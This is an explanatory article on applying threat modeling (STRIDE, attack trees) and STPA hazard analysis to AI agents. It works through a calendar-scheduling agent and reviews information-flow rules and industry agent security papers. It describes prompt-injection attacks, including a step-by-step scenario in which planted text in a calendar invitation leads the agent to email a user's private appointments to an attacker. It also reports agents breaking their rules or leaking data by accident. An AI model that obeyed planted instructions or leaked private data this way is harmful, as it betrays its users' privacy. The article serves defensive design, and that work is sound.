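# Threat Modeling and Accident Analysis for AI Agents

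## Two ways to look for what an AI agent could do wrong

Threat modeling and accident analysis are two engineering practices for working out how a system can cause harm. In threat modeling, which is part of computer security, engineers search a design, usually before it is built, for ways someone could attack or abuse it. Accident analysis is part of safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Its practitioners look for ways a system could injure people or destroy property without anyone intending harm. Researchers have begun to apply both practices to AI agents, systems in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling tools.

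### What an agent does, and how it goes wrong

An agent runs in a loop. The model reads its input, such as a user's request and a few documents, and plans. It may then make a tool call, a request to run an outside function such as sending an email or deleting a file. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model plans again. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that the risk comes more from how tool calls combine than from single calls, because the output of one tool can determine which tool the model picks next and what it passes along. A programmer fixes most of that sequence in advance in ordinary software, but an agent's model chooses it during the run, so nobody knows it beforehand.

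Sometimes an attacker causes an agent to do harm. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted text led an agent to read private files and post their contents publicly. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. An agent can also delete the wrong file without any attacker involved, because it misjudged what the file was for.

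Harm can also occur when every part of a system works. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for safety engineers, describe a day when the car ferries of Washington State came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device in the parked rental cars, and nothing could drive off until enough tow trucks arrived.

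### Threat modeling, step by step

Microsoft has had a written method for threat modeling since 1999, according to *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008). Adam Shostack, who ran the company's threat modeling process and training when he wrote the paper, later reduced the work to four plain questions. He explains their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

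He begins with "What are we working on?" Most teams answer by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows processes (running code), data stores, external entities such as people or other companies' servers, and the data flows that connect them. Microsoft's diagrams typically held between 10 and 150 elements. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a small company's system in which language models process customers' emails and write market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities.

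The team draws trust boundaries on the diagram, usually as dotted lines. A trust boundary marks a place where data or commands pass between parties that the designers trust to different degrees, which is where attackers tend to first gain access. Agents have more of these boundaries than most software. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists several, including those crossed when data or commands pass from outside content into the model's context, from stored memory into a new session, from an agent to a tool, and from one agent to another. The boundary around the context is unusual because the model may follow a sentence on a web page as an instruction, even though the programmer regards the page as data.

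STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, is the usual aid for answering "What can go wrong?" Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented it at Microsoft to help developers recognize common attacks on software, according to *STRIDE* (Packt), a chapter of Shostack's textbook. The examples below come from Shostack's 2008 magazine column, *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*.

| Threat | Property at stake | Example |
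|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing a packet as it crosses the network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying that you sent an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Publishing a list of customers |
| Denial of service | Availability | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A stranger on the internet running commands |

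For each element of the diagram, the team considers the threats that usually affect that kind of element. For example, a data store can leak or be tampered with, and if it holds logs, someone may want to erase them to deny what they did. Microsoft replaced brainstorming with this method because brainstorming results were hard to repeat and the group had no way of knowing what it had overlooked.

An analyst who wants to follow one danger further can build an attack tree. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, introduced the idea with a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, sits at the root, and the branches are ways to get there: pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination. Most nodes are OR nodes, where any one branch will do. Some are AND nodes. To overhear the combination, a thief must listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. Once the analyst has put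 a cost on every leaf, the costs move up the tree by a simple rule:

- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest branch
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its branches

In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If that person were paid enough that the bribe had to be $80,000, the cheapest attack would be a different one at $60,000, presumably hiring thugs. An analyst can therefore use the tree to rank threats and put a value on a defense, but only by knowing something about the attackers, because a bored graduate student, unlike organized crime, will not pay bribes.

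Practitioners agree least about how to rank threats. Microsoft for a time used a score called DREAD, which combined damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Shostack objected that it added up numbers whose scales nobody had defined, which made a judgment look like a calculation. His 2008 column advised readers to put a lock on the door before worrying about someone cutting the wire to the alarm. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* now marks DREAD as deprecated. It also deprecates attack trees, on the ground that building them takes more security expertise than most teams have.

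The remaining questions are "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good job?" To answer the first, the team redesigns the risky part, adds a standard defense, or documents that it accepts the risk. To answer the second, it checks that the diagram still matches the code and that every threat on the list has an owner. None of this depends on the technology. Shostack uses the same questions to read a paper on agent security in the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Google's approach to AI Agents*.

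### Starting from attackers, assets or the design

A threat modeler can start from attackers and what they are able to do, from assets worth stealing or damaging, or from the system's design. Shostack compares these approaches to thinking about a house, where you might worry about burglars, the jewelry, or where the windows are. He writes that starting from attackers works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine, but less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers.

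Shostack came to prefer focusing on the design partly from watching engineers. Microsoft used to tell them to "think like an attacker", but this meant nothing to many of them, and few admitted it. He compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. In O'Reilly's *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, another chapter of his textbook, he calls a focus on software usually the most appropriate of the three. According to Microsoft's training page *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches*, the company's engineers also focus on software and leave the study of attackers mainly to the teams that test systems by breaking into them.

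This matters for any comparison with accident analysis, because an analyst who examines a diagram element by element can start without assuming an attacker. Several of the STRIDE categories don't require one either. For example, a customer list becomes public whether a thief or a careless clerk posts it. Shostack deliberately worded "What can go wrong?" broadly to allow more kinds of answer, but people habitually read it more narrowly. The beginner's guide from his own firm explains the phrase as the effects of successful attacks by malicious actors, and a team that reads it that way will tend to overlook mistakes like the clerk's.

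Scope is a second source of blind spots. At Microsoft, each small team usually modeled its own feature, so a problem that arose between two features could easily be missing from both diagrams. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Shostack notes that some practitioners worry about threats that are visible only when you look at the whole system. He is wary of pursuing them because the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings that the people in the room can do anything about. That is a reasonable position for a team with a product to ship, but if Doshi and colleagues are right about where the risk lies, a team that takes it won't look for some of the harms that agents are most likely to cause.

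STRIDE misses threats even within its own scope. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call it the de facto baseline in the field, and cite an earlier evaluation that found it slow and prone to overlooking threats. They also applied three newer methods, all adapted to AI, to the email system and found that these covered little of the risk from outside suppliers and few of the security problems that involve people.

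### Accidents as chains of failures

Safety engineers have their own checklists, and most are older. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every part of a system, how each can fail, and what would happen as a result. In a fault tree, the analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through AND and OR branches to the failures that could cause it. Attack trees have the same structure, with the attacker's goal at the top instead of the accident.

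Both methods assume that an accident is a chain of events. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under operating pressure, and fragments hit someone. On this view, preventing an accident means breaking the chain with stronger parts, a barrier, or a backup. The analyst can also estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures into a probability for the whole chain.

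The arithmetic assumes that parts fail at random and that each part behaves the same way alone as it does alongside others. This is roughly true of pumps and valves, but software doesn't wear out, and it does what its code specifies every time, even when the specification is wrong. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) notes that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and argues that their assumptions about causes are no longer complete. For example, the Boeing 787's manufacturer had predicted that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The system that should have cleared the smoke then lost power because another unit had shut it down in response to the low battery voltage, as its designers intended. Leveson points out in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* that all the software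 met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

The handbook also describes a simpler accident. Thrust reversers help slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until the aircraft has landed. The software detects landing partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they spin. On one very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water without spinning up, so the software kept the reversers locked and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. No part broke, so an analyst going down a parts list and asking how each one might break would have had trouble finding this problem.

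### STAMP and the four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a different model of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident is a failure to enforce a safety constraint, such as the rule that two aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. Enforcement can fail because a part breaks, a requirement is missing, or a controller acts on an outdated picture of the world. STAMP is a set of assumptions about causes. The procedures based on it are STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), for anticipating accidents, and CAST, for analyzing accidents that have already happened.

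"Control" here means anything that directs a process, such as a computer opening a valve, a manager setting priorities, a maintenance schedule, a regulation, or the incentive created by an insurance premium. It does not refer specifically to AI control, the research program that aims to keep an AI system from doing damage even if the system is working against its developers.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate STPA with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The analyst and the people with a stake in the system first agree on which losses are unacceptable, such as injury to people or damage to the aircraft. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. One example is "the aircraft slows down too little after landing". Designers cannot control the terrain or whether the runway is wet, but they can influence deceleration. Leveson and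 Thomas warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause, and an analyst who names a part this early will overlook causes in which the part works properly. The analyst then restates the hazard as a constraint that the aircraft must slow at a certain rate within a certain time after touchdown.

Then the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each process, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The crew arms the automatic brake controller, which commands the wheel brakes. Wheel speed and the weight on the wheels come back up as feedback. Every controller has a process model, its picture of the state of the thing it controls, and that picture can be wrong. An arrow in the diagram shows only that a command can be sent. The receiver may not obey it, which is important to remember when the receiver is a language model.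 An AI agent appears in the diagram as a controller. It issues tool calls, reads the results, and acts on the picture of the files or the inbox that it forms from those results.

In the third step the analyst takes every command and asks how it could create a hazard. For the brake command, the possibilities include these:

- The controller does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it.
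- It brakes during a normal takeoff.
- It brakes too late after touchdown.
- It stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed.

Each of these is an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories (withheld, given, mistimed, wrong duration) provably complete, and it is hard to think of another way a command can be wrong. But whether a command is dangerous depends on the circumstances, and no list of categories can guarantee that the analyst will think of the dangerous ones. Braking, for example, is harmless in itself but may be fatal during takeoff.

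The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not be carried out. For example, an armed controller might fail to brake after landing because its process model still shows the aircraft in the air, since the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and no touchdown signal has arrived. This scenario, which analysis alone can produce, is nearly the same as the thrust-reverser accident. The wheel speed might also drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working, so that the process model shows the aircraft as stopped. A correct command can also be lost because of bad wiring. An analyst concerned with security also considers at each point whether an adversary could be the cause, for example by faking the wheel-speed signal or blocking the command. STPA-Sec, an extension of the method, builds on that addition.

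The analyst never estimates how likely anything is or assumes that a safeguard will work. A backup brake does not remove an entry from the list, since in the worst case the backup fails too. STPA also examines a control structure as designed, but some structures degrade with use. Analysts concerned about this use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) frames the question as whether a control structure that works as designed can still degrade through ordinary use.

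### What it means to have found a harm

The structure of each method determines which harms an analyst can record with it. An attack tree starts from someone's goal, so it can't represent a harm that nobody wants. A fault tree traces a harm back to failures, so it has little to show when nothing has failed. STPA avoids both limits by starting from the loss, but it takes a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies a version of STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, with a language model doing much of the listing. It identifies 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merges the hazards into 50. Some are useful and far from obvious, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. But the paper designs safeguards for only three of the 50, and identifying a hazard doesn't protect anyone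 until someone acts on it.

A long list of possible harms also makes it easy to overrate a method after an incident, because entries like "information disclosure" or "the agent takes a harmful action" can be read as predictions of nearly anything. A stricter test is whether, in each case, the method would have led a competent analyst to write down the harm before it happened, given only the design as it stood at the time. The entry must be specific enough that an engineer reading it would have known what to change.

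## A calendar agent analyzed by both methods

Doshi and colleagues illustrate their approach with an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. After each edit to the calendar, the agent looks for overlapping events, moves or cancels meetings as needed, and notifies the other participants. It has three tools: `list_events` returns every event with its details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address.

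In the example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease from noon to one the next day, which overlaps with a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user says yes. The agent then emails colleagues a notification that reveals the appointment. There is no attacker. The user approved the change beforehand, but the agent had asked only about the new time, not about what the email would say.

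This agent is small enough to analyze in full with both methods. Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA loosely. They list the stakeholders and what each of them values, turn each value into a loss, and derive requirements from the losses. They don't draw a control structure or include a table of unsafe control actions. Hong and colleagues also start from stakeholders in their analysis of a hiking-trail chatbot. They continue to unsafe control actions, but only for one command, a data scientist's change to the model or its prompts. The hazards, tables and scenarios below therefore illustrate how the complete procedures would run on the calendar agent, and are not results from either paper.

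### STPA: losses, hazards and control structure

The user values privacy and the other attendees value hearing about changes promptly, so Doshi and colleagues derive one loss from each. They also mention that the agent could overwrite a critical event, which suggests a third loss.

- L1: Someone learns private information about the user or an attendee.
- L2: People miss a meeting or turn up at the wrong time.
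- L3: The user loses an appointment or a record that is hard to replace.

Three hazards lead to these losses:

- H1: An email or a shared event shows a reader private details that the reader has no right to see (L1).
- H2: The calendar and the attendees disagree about when a meeting takes place (L2).
- H3: The calendar no longer matches the user's real commitments (L2, L3).

H1 is about the email because the agent's designers can control whether it contains the news, but not whether Bob keeps the news to himself. "The model makes something up" doesn't belong on the list because it is only one possible cause. In the medical case, the email may have been entirely accurate.

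The control structure has two controllers, the user and the agent.

| Controller | What it directs | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | Calendar edits, answers to questions | The agent's questions, the updated calendar |
| Agent | Calendar | `update_event` | Results of `list_events` |
| Agent | Attendees | `send_email` | None |

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* notes that drawing this diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. The diagram exposes that flaw in the calendar agent. Doshi and colleagues see negotiation over email as one advantage of using an agent, but none of the three tools reads replies, so the agent has no way to find out if Bob can't make three o'clock.

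### Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios

The next step is to take each command that changes something and consider the four ways it could create a hazard.

| Type | `send_email` | `update_event` |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves a meeting and does not email one of the attendees (H2) | The agent leaves a meeting where it was after the user agreed to move it (H3) |
| Given | The agent emails an attendee details of a private event that the attendee has no part in (H1) | The agent moves an event that the user cannot reschedule, such as a court date (H3); the agent writes a private reason for a move into an event that others can see (H1) |
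| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent announces a new time before the change has gone through (H2) | The agent moves a meeting after attendees have set out for it (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Each entry includes the circumstances that make the command dangerous. The agent is supposed to email Bob about his own meeting, and doing so is hazardous only when the email also contains something from an event that isn't his. The handbook requires the analyst to describe the actual circumstances in this step and leave the controller's mistaken picture of them for the next.

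The last row is empty because the handbook reserves it for commands that have a duration, like braking, and a tool call is over as soon as it is made. An analyst should still check that the other rows cover any problem that might seem to belong there. If the agent notifies three of five attendees and then stops, the problem appears under "not given" for the remaining two. If it moves a whole weekly series when only one meeting was in conflict, the problem appears under "given", because the command moved too many meetings.

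The entry about writing a private reason into a shared event is easy to miss. Doing this has the same effect as the medical leak but involves no email, so someone who had only heard the story about Bob might filter outgoing mail and leave shared events unprotected.

Two loss scenarios show how entries in the table could arise. The first explains the medical leak. The agent calls `list_events` to find the conflict, and the tool returns every event in full, which puts the private appointment next to the meeting with Bob in the model's context. People usually give a reason when they move a meeting, and a model that learned from their writing is likely to do the same. Nothing in the tool's output shows who may know about the appointment. The handbook lists this kind of gap, where necessary information does not exist anywhere in the design, as a cause of a faulty process model. An engineer could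 change the tool so that it returns only "busy" for events the agent isn't moving, or attach a list of permitted readers to each event.

In the other scenario, the agent announces a change that was never made. It calls `update_event`, but the calendar service is slow and the call ends without a clear result. The agent assumes the meeting has moved and emails Bob the new time. A colleague who relied on the calendar comes at noon, and Bob comes at three. According to the handbook, controllers commonly go wrong by assuming that an earlier command worked, especially when they have no feedback to show otherwise. Here the feedback is available, so the fix is for the agent to call `list_events` again before sending anything.

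### A threat model of the same agent

A data flow diagram of the agent shows the user, the attendees and any outsiders as external entities, the agent as a process, and the calendar as a data store. Invitations flow into the calendar, events flow from the calendar to the agent, and the agent sends changes back to the calendar and emails to attendees.

Doshi and colleagues don't specify who can add events, but workplace calendars commonly accept invitations from outside the company. An outsider's invitation crosses a trust boundary when the calendar stores it. Its text crosses another when `list_events` copies it into the model's context, in the same form as an event the user typed. A designer who thinks of the calendar as the user's own data could easily overlook this second boundary.

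STRIDE yields at least one entry for each of its six types.

| Threat | Entry for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider sends an invitation in the name of the user's manager, and the agent moves other meetings to make room |
| Tampering | An attendee edits a shared event so that the agent reschedules a rival's meeting |
| Repudiation | The user denies having sent an email, and no log shows whether the user or the agent wrote it |
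| Information disclosure | Text in an invitation causes the agent to email the user's private appointments to an outsider |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the calendar with overlapping invitations, and the agent keeps rescheduling and sending mail |
| Elevation of privilege | An outsider who may only propose a meeting gains the power, through the agent, to change other events |

The disclosure entry describes a prompt injection, which could proceed like this:

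1. The attacker sends an invitation that overlaps with an existing meeting. The description asks whoever reschedules it to include the user's other appointments in the notice, so that everyone can find a time.
2. The calendar stores the invitation, and the agent starts work on the conflict.
3. `list_events` returns the private appointments and the planted request together.
4. The model follows the request, moves the attacker's event, and emails the list to everyone attending it, including the attacker.

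To anyone watching the tool calls, the last step looks routine, since the agent is supposed to notify attendees.

Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack, according to the blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They planted instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event to attack an agent that could also run code on the user's computer. The blog cites a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out. The calendar agent has all three, because `list_events` brings in private data and untrusted content, and `send_email` can send messages out.

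### Where the lists agree and differ

Both lists include emails that leak private details and meetings that move when they shouldn't, but the entries would lead an engineer to different fixes. The threat model points to invitations from outside, and removing suspicious text from those would not protect a private appointment that the user entered.

Only the STPA table includes the agent's failure to send the email. The closest STRIDE category is denial of service, but every service is running normally and Bob hasn't heard about the change. The premature announcement is also missing from the threat model, because nobody has tampered with anything and the email came from the user's account.

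The missing log, the flood of invitations and the forged invitation appear only on the STRIDE list. An STPA analyst could find the forged invitation by considering what false information the agent might receive, and the handbook adds a question about adversaries at that step. The analyst would be less likely to find the missing log, because it doesn't hurt anyone at the time. It would come up only if a stakeholder had named accountability as something they could lose.

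Some harms are on neither list. Suppose the user has treatment every second Tuesday at noon, and the agent moves any conflicting meeting without giving a reason. No single email contains anything private, but after a few months Bob can guess that the user has a standing appointment, and perhaps what kind. An analyst examines one command at a time with the STPA table and one element of the diagram at a time with STRIDE, so neither method leads the analyst to information revealed by a pattern across emails.

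### STRIDE without the attacker

The comparison may seem unfair to STRIDE because its "information disclosure" category doesn't mention an attacker. A team that didn't require an attacker could have listed the medical leak there.

Such a team would look at the flow from the agent to Bob and write "the email could disclose private information". The entry is correct, but it may not show an engineer what to change. The usual defenses against disclosure on a data flow are encryption and access control, which stop anyone but the intended recipient from reading a message. Bob is the intended recipient, so an engineer could encrypt the mail, verify Bob's address and close the entry, and the agent would still tell Bob about the appointment. To prevent that, someone has to work out which facts in the calendar Bob is allowed to know. STRIDE doesn't require this step, whereas an entry in the STPA table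 is incomplete until the analyst has stated when an email to Bob does harm.

There is good evidence on the other side. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) discusses a company rule that refunds above $50 need approval. An attack or an honest mistake could break the rule, and people call the same wording a security rule or a safety rule depending on which of these they have in mind. In Microsoft's 2026 article *Information-flow control*, security engineers describe an accident very like the medical leak. A user asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not entitled to them yet. The agent may send him the figures without any attack. The article advises assuming that a model's mistake or an injected instruction can cause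 anything the agent is able to do for its user.

So the objection is right about the leak, as long as the team also asks who may read each piece of data. Microsoft's engineers do ask this, but the six-item checklist doesn't prompt them to. Dropping the attacker from the analysis doesn't help with the email that never reaches Bob, because none of the six categories describes that failure well.

The example is weak evidence about which method finds more harms. Doshi and colleagues chose the medical leak to illustrate a process based on STPA, and anyone filling in either table now already knows about the leak. The exercise can show how each method would record the harm and what an engineer would do with the entry, but not how often an analyst would have thought of the harm unprompted.

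### From requirements to enforceable rules

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from the losses they identified. Notification emails may include an event's time, place, title and description, but no private information unless the user authorizes it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell the other attendees. A model that receives these requirements as instructions will probably follow them most of the time. Doshi and colleagues want a guarantee, so they restate both as rules that ordinary software can check.

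Their first rule, SPEC1, makes the details of every event private to people who aren't attending it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no `send_email` call may contain data that is private to its recipient. SPEC2 requires that one email to every attendee directly follow each `update_event` call. Software outside the agent would intercept every tool call before it runs and treat it in one of four ways:

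- Blocklist: the software refuses the call, for example when private data would flow into `send_email`.
- Mustlist: the software requires a call, such as the email to each attendee after an update.
- Allowlist: the software lets a call through without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- Confirmation: the user decides, for example whether an email may include something private.

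The tiers are meant to reduce the number of questions users face. Doshi and colleagues point out that people who see too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention.

The mustlist is harder to enforce than the others. A gate can refuse every other call until the emails have gone out, but if the model ends its run after `update_event`, the gate has nothing left to refuse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) recounts from earlier work on programs that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress and insert actions. Here, the gate would send the missing email itself.

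SPEC1 also has a gap, visible in the table of unsafe control actions. It restricts only `send_email`, so it would let the agent put the private reason into the shared event with `update_event`.

To apply such rules, the software has to know which data is private and what each tool can do. MCP lets a tool's supplier declare, for example, that the tool only reads data, but these declarations are optional hints. MCP's maintainers warn that an untrusted supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for at least what a tool can do, whether data is confidential, and whether the data's source is trustworthy. The software could then block any flow of private data to a tool labeled as writing to the outside, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". If `update_event` were labeled as writing to the outside for shared events, this broader rule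 would close the gap in SPEC1.

The researchers checked the idea in Alloy, a modeling language based on first-order logic. Their model contains execution steps, tools and labeled messages, and a condition called `private_leak` that is true whenever private data reaches a tool not authorized to receive it. Alloy's analyzer tries every possible run up to a fixed size. Without the rules, it quickly found runs that leaked private data by email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found no leaks, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants, so the rules don't prevent leaks simply by blocking all email. The check covers only runs within the size limit, and its results apply to real software only if the labels are correct and the software behaves like the model.

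### Why one rule can stop both the accident and the attack

Microsoft's article gives the arithmetic for a rule of this kind. Each piece of data carries a list of permitted readers, and text derived from several pieces may go only to people on every list:

readers(text) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

In the medical case, only the user may read the appointment, while the user and Bob may read the meeting. An email that draws on both may be read only by {user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}. Bob isn't in that set, so the software stops the email. In the injection, the user and the attacker may read the attacker's invitation, so the result is {user} ∩ {user, attacker} = {user}, and the software stops that email too. The calculation doesn't depend on why the model wrote the text, so the result is the same for a mistake and an attack.

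Rules based on trust don't have this property. To prevent the GitHub attack, Microsoft uses a rule that an agent may not post publicly once it has read both private data and untrusted content. If every event in the calendar came from the user or trusted colleagues, a rule like this would let the medical email through. The article's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel has the same weakness, because it allows any message that the agent composed from trusted data alone, even if some members of the channel have no right to read the content. Users can then share things deliberately, but the agent can also share them by accident. Doshi and colleagues complain that most work on information flow in agents concentrates on prompt injection, a focus that can miss accidental sharing of this kind.

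The reader-list rule has a drawback. `list_events` returns everything at once, so after one call the whole context is as private as the most private event in it, and the software would block even an email that said only "moved to three". GitHub's engineers accepted this drawback when they added labels to the company's MCP server. They explain in the documentation on pkg.go.dev that one private repository makes an entire list of search results private, because once the agent has the items in its context, it can copy them anywhere together.

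For the calendar agent, that would mean a confirmation request for nearly every notification. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or allowing emails that follow an approved template. Even an email that follows the template reveals that the user is busy at noon, so the designers have to decide that this disclosure is acceptable.

### What researchers have built since

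Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model, not a running agent, and deferred building the software that would enforce their rules. No follow-up appears to have built the calendar agent, but others have built parts of the design.

Microsoft's prototypes come closest to the labeling scheme. An experimental setting in GitHub's command-line coding agent tracks labels between tool calls and checks them before each call, though only for selected tools. A common standard is further off. GitHub and OpenAI staff drafted a proposal to add trust and sensitivity labels to the Model Context Protocol, but in late November 2026 it was not in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals. Labels from outside suppliers also still have to be taken on trust. Adam, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, address this by analyzing a tool's code to find out what it does,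 then running the tool in a sandbox that checks its actions.

Hong, She and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the calendar paper, put enforceable rules into running agents. They used three benchmarks: an airline's customer service, a voice assistant in a car, and a medical records system. They judged that software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements that applied to the agents. Most of those 93 needed only a simple check inside a tool, such as confirming that the person canceling a ticket owns it. Only five needed the information-flow or ordering rules that the calendar agent depends on, probably because most rules in these benchmarks concern whether a single call is allowed, while the calendar agent's medical leak comes from a combination of calls.

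Without the checks, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 23% of ordinary runs with the standard tools, even though its instructions contained all the rules. With the checks, it broke none, because the software refuses every call that would count as a violation. The agents didn't get worse at their tasks. The car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, and the airline agent's barely changed, from 68% to 70%. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with an explanation lets the agent try again in a safer way.

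A later test supports that explanation but is less favorable overall. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports on a gate whose policy is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Across several models on an updated airline and customer-service benchmark, the success rate was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% when the gate explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When the gate refused without explaining, the rate fell to 68.9%, a drop that was probably not due to chance.

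The link from hazard analysis to enforced rules is weaker than these results might suggest. For the medical agent, Hong and colleagues had a language model run STPA, which produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They kept a random 4%, then merged, sampled again and split those to get 38. They added 50 requirements that a model had written directly, and wrote checks for 23 of the resulting 88. Random sampling therefore determined which hazards from the analysis were kept, and no safety expert looked for the serious ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes software that automatically translated more of the 88 rules into enforceable form. Its evaluation measured how much the rules blocked, but not whether the agent could still do its job.

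All of this depends on the agent having a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules that applied across tasks. Even for the calendar agent, some hazards are hard to prevent with enforceable rules. Software can check who may read an event, but it can't easily check whether a client meeting matters more than a dentist's appointment. A designer could replace that judgment with a cruder rule, such as never moving an event the user has marked as fixed, but this would protect only the events the user remembered to mark.

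## What Google's and Microsoft's agent security papers list and leave out

The calendar agent has one job and three tools, so an analyst can examine every command it could give. Google and Microsoft offer agents that do many jobs, and their customers build more, so both companies have published general lists of risks that engineers can apply to their own designs. Other organizations have done the same, including the software security nonprofit OWASP. Microsoft (2026) describes OWASP's December 2025 list as a reference framework for defenders.

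A general list can't include Bob or the medical appointment. At best, it prompts an engineer to write down that kind of harm for a particular agent, in enough detail to show what needs changing. Whether it does may depend on how the people who compiled it looked for harms. Google's engineers worked through a diagram of a typical agent. Microsoft's security testers report using FMEA, a safety engineering method that examines a system part by part, yet nearly everything they added in 2026 is about attackers.

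### Google's walk through a typical agent

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, draw a single agent and follow information through it, from the user's request to the answer on the screen. They note a security problem at each stage:

- Input: the agent has trouble telling the user's commands from text in an email or on a web page.
- System instructions: the developer's standing instructions go into the same prompt as the user's request and outside data, so designers have to mark clearly which is which.
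- Planning: the model plans in a loop, and each pass is another chance for faulty logic or hijacking. Problems can compound from one pass to the next.
- Tool use: a bad plan now has real effects, and a tool from another company may come with a deceptive description.
- Memory: an agent may save a planted instruction as a fact and act on it in a later, unrelated task.
- Display: the agent's answer may contain an image link that sends private data to an attacker when the application loads it.

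Most of these notes are about attackers. The main exception is the note on planning, which lists flawed logic and drift from the user's intent alongside hijacking.

Díaz and colleagues don't name a method for finding the problems. Shostack writes on the Shostack + Friends Blog that the paper has the main components of a threat model, though Google doesn't call it one. He treats it as a template for people building agents, who start from Google's generic threats and add more specific ones.

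Díaz and colleagues single out two main risks. One is rogue actions, meaning agent behavior that is unintended, harmful or against policy. They name prompt injection as a key cause, but say rogue actions can also occur without malicious input. If a user writes "email Mike about the project update", the agent may pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential information. It may also misread the buttons on a complicated website and buy something by accident. An engineer could act on these examples. Díaz and colleagues ask designers, for instance, whether the agent can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous instruction.

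The other risk is sensitive data disclosure, in which an agent improperly reveals private information. That definition doesn't require an attacker, but every route the paper describes involves one. The attacker gets the agent to fetch private data and put it in a web address or a note attached to a code change, or manipulates the agent's answer so that displaying it leaks the data.

Sending a message to the wrong Mike also discloses information, but Díaz and colleagues list it only under rogue actions. An engineer who learns about accidental leaks from that example will think to confirm the recipient. That wouldn't have prevented the calendar agent's leak, because the agent wrote to the right Bob but told him too much. Díaz and colleagues do ask designers what stops an agent from exposing privileged information in less privileged contexts. A careful engineer could work out the risk of the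 medical leak from that question, but the paper gives no example of it.

Google's two risks also leave out harm from what an agent fails to do. In Google's design, software called a policy engine checks each action before it runs and can allow it, block it or ask the user. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask about those between $100 and $500. The policy engine has no counterpart to Doshi and colleagues' mustlist, which would require the agent to send the email telling Bob that his meeting has moved.

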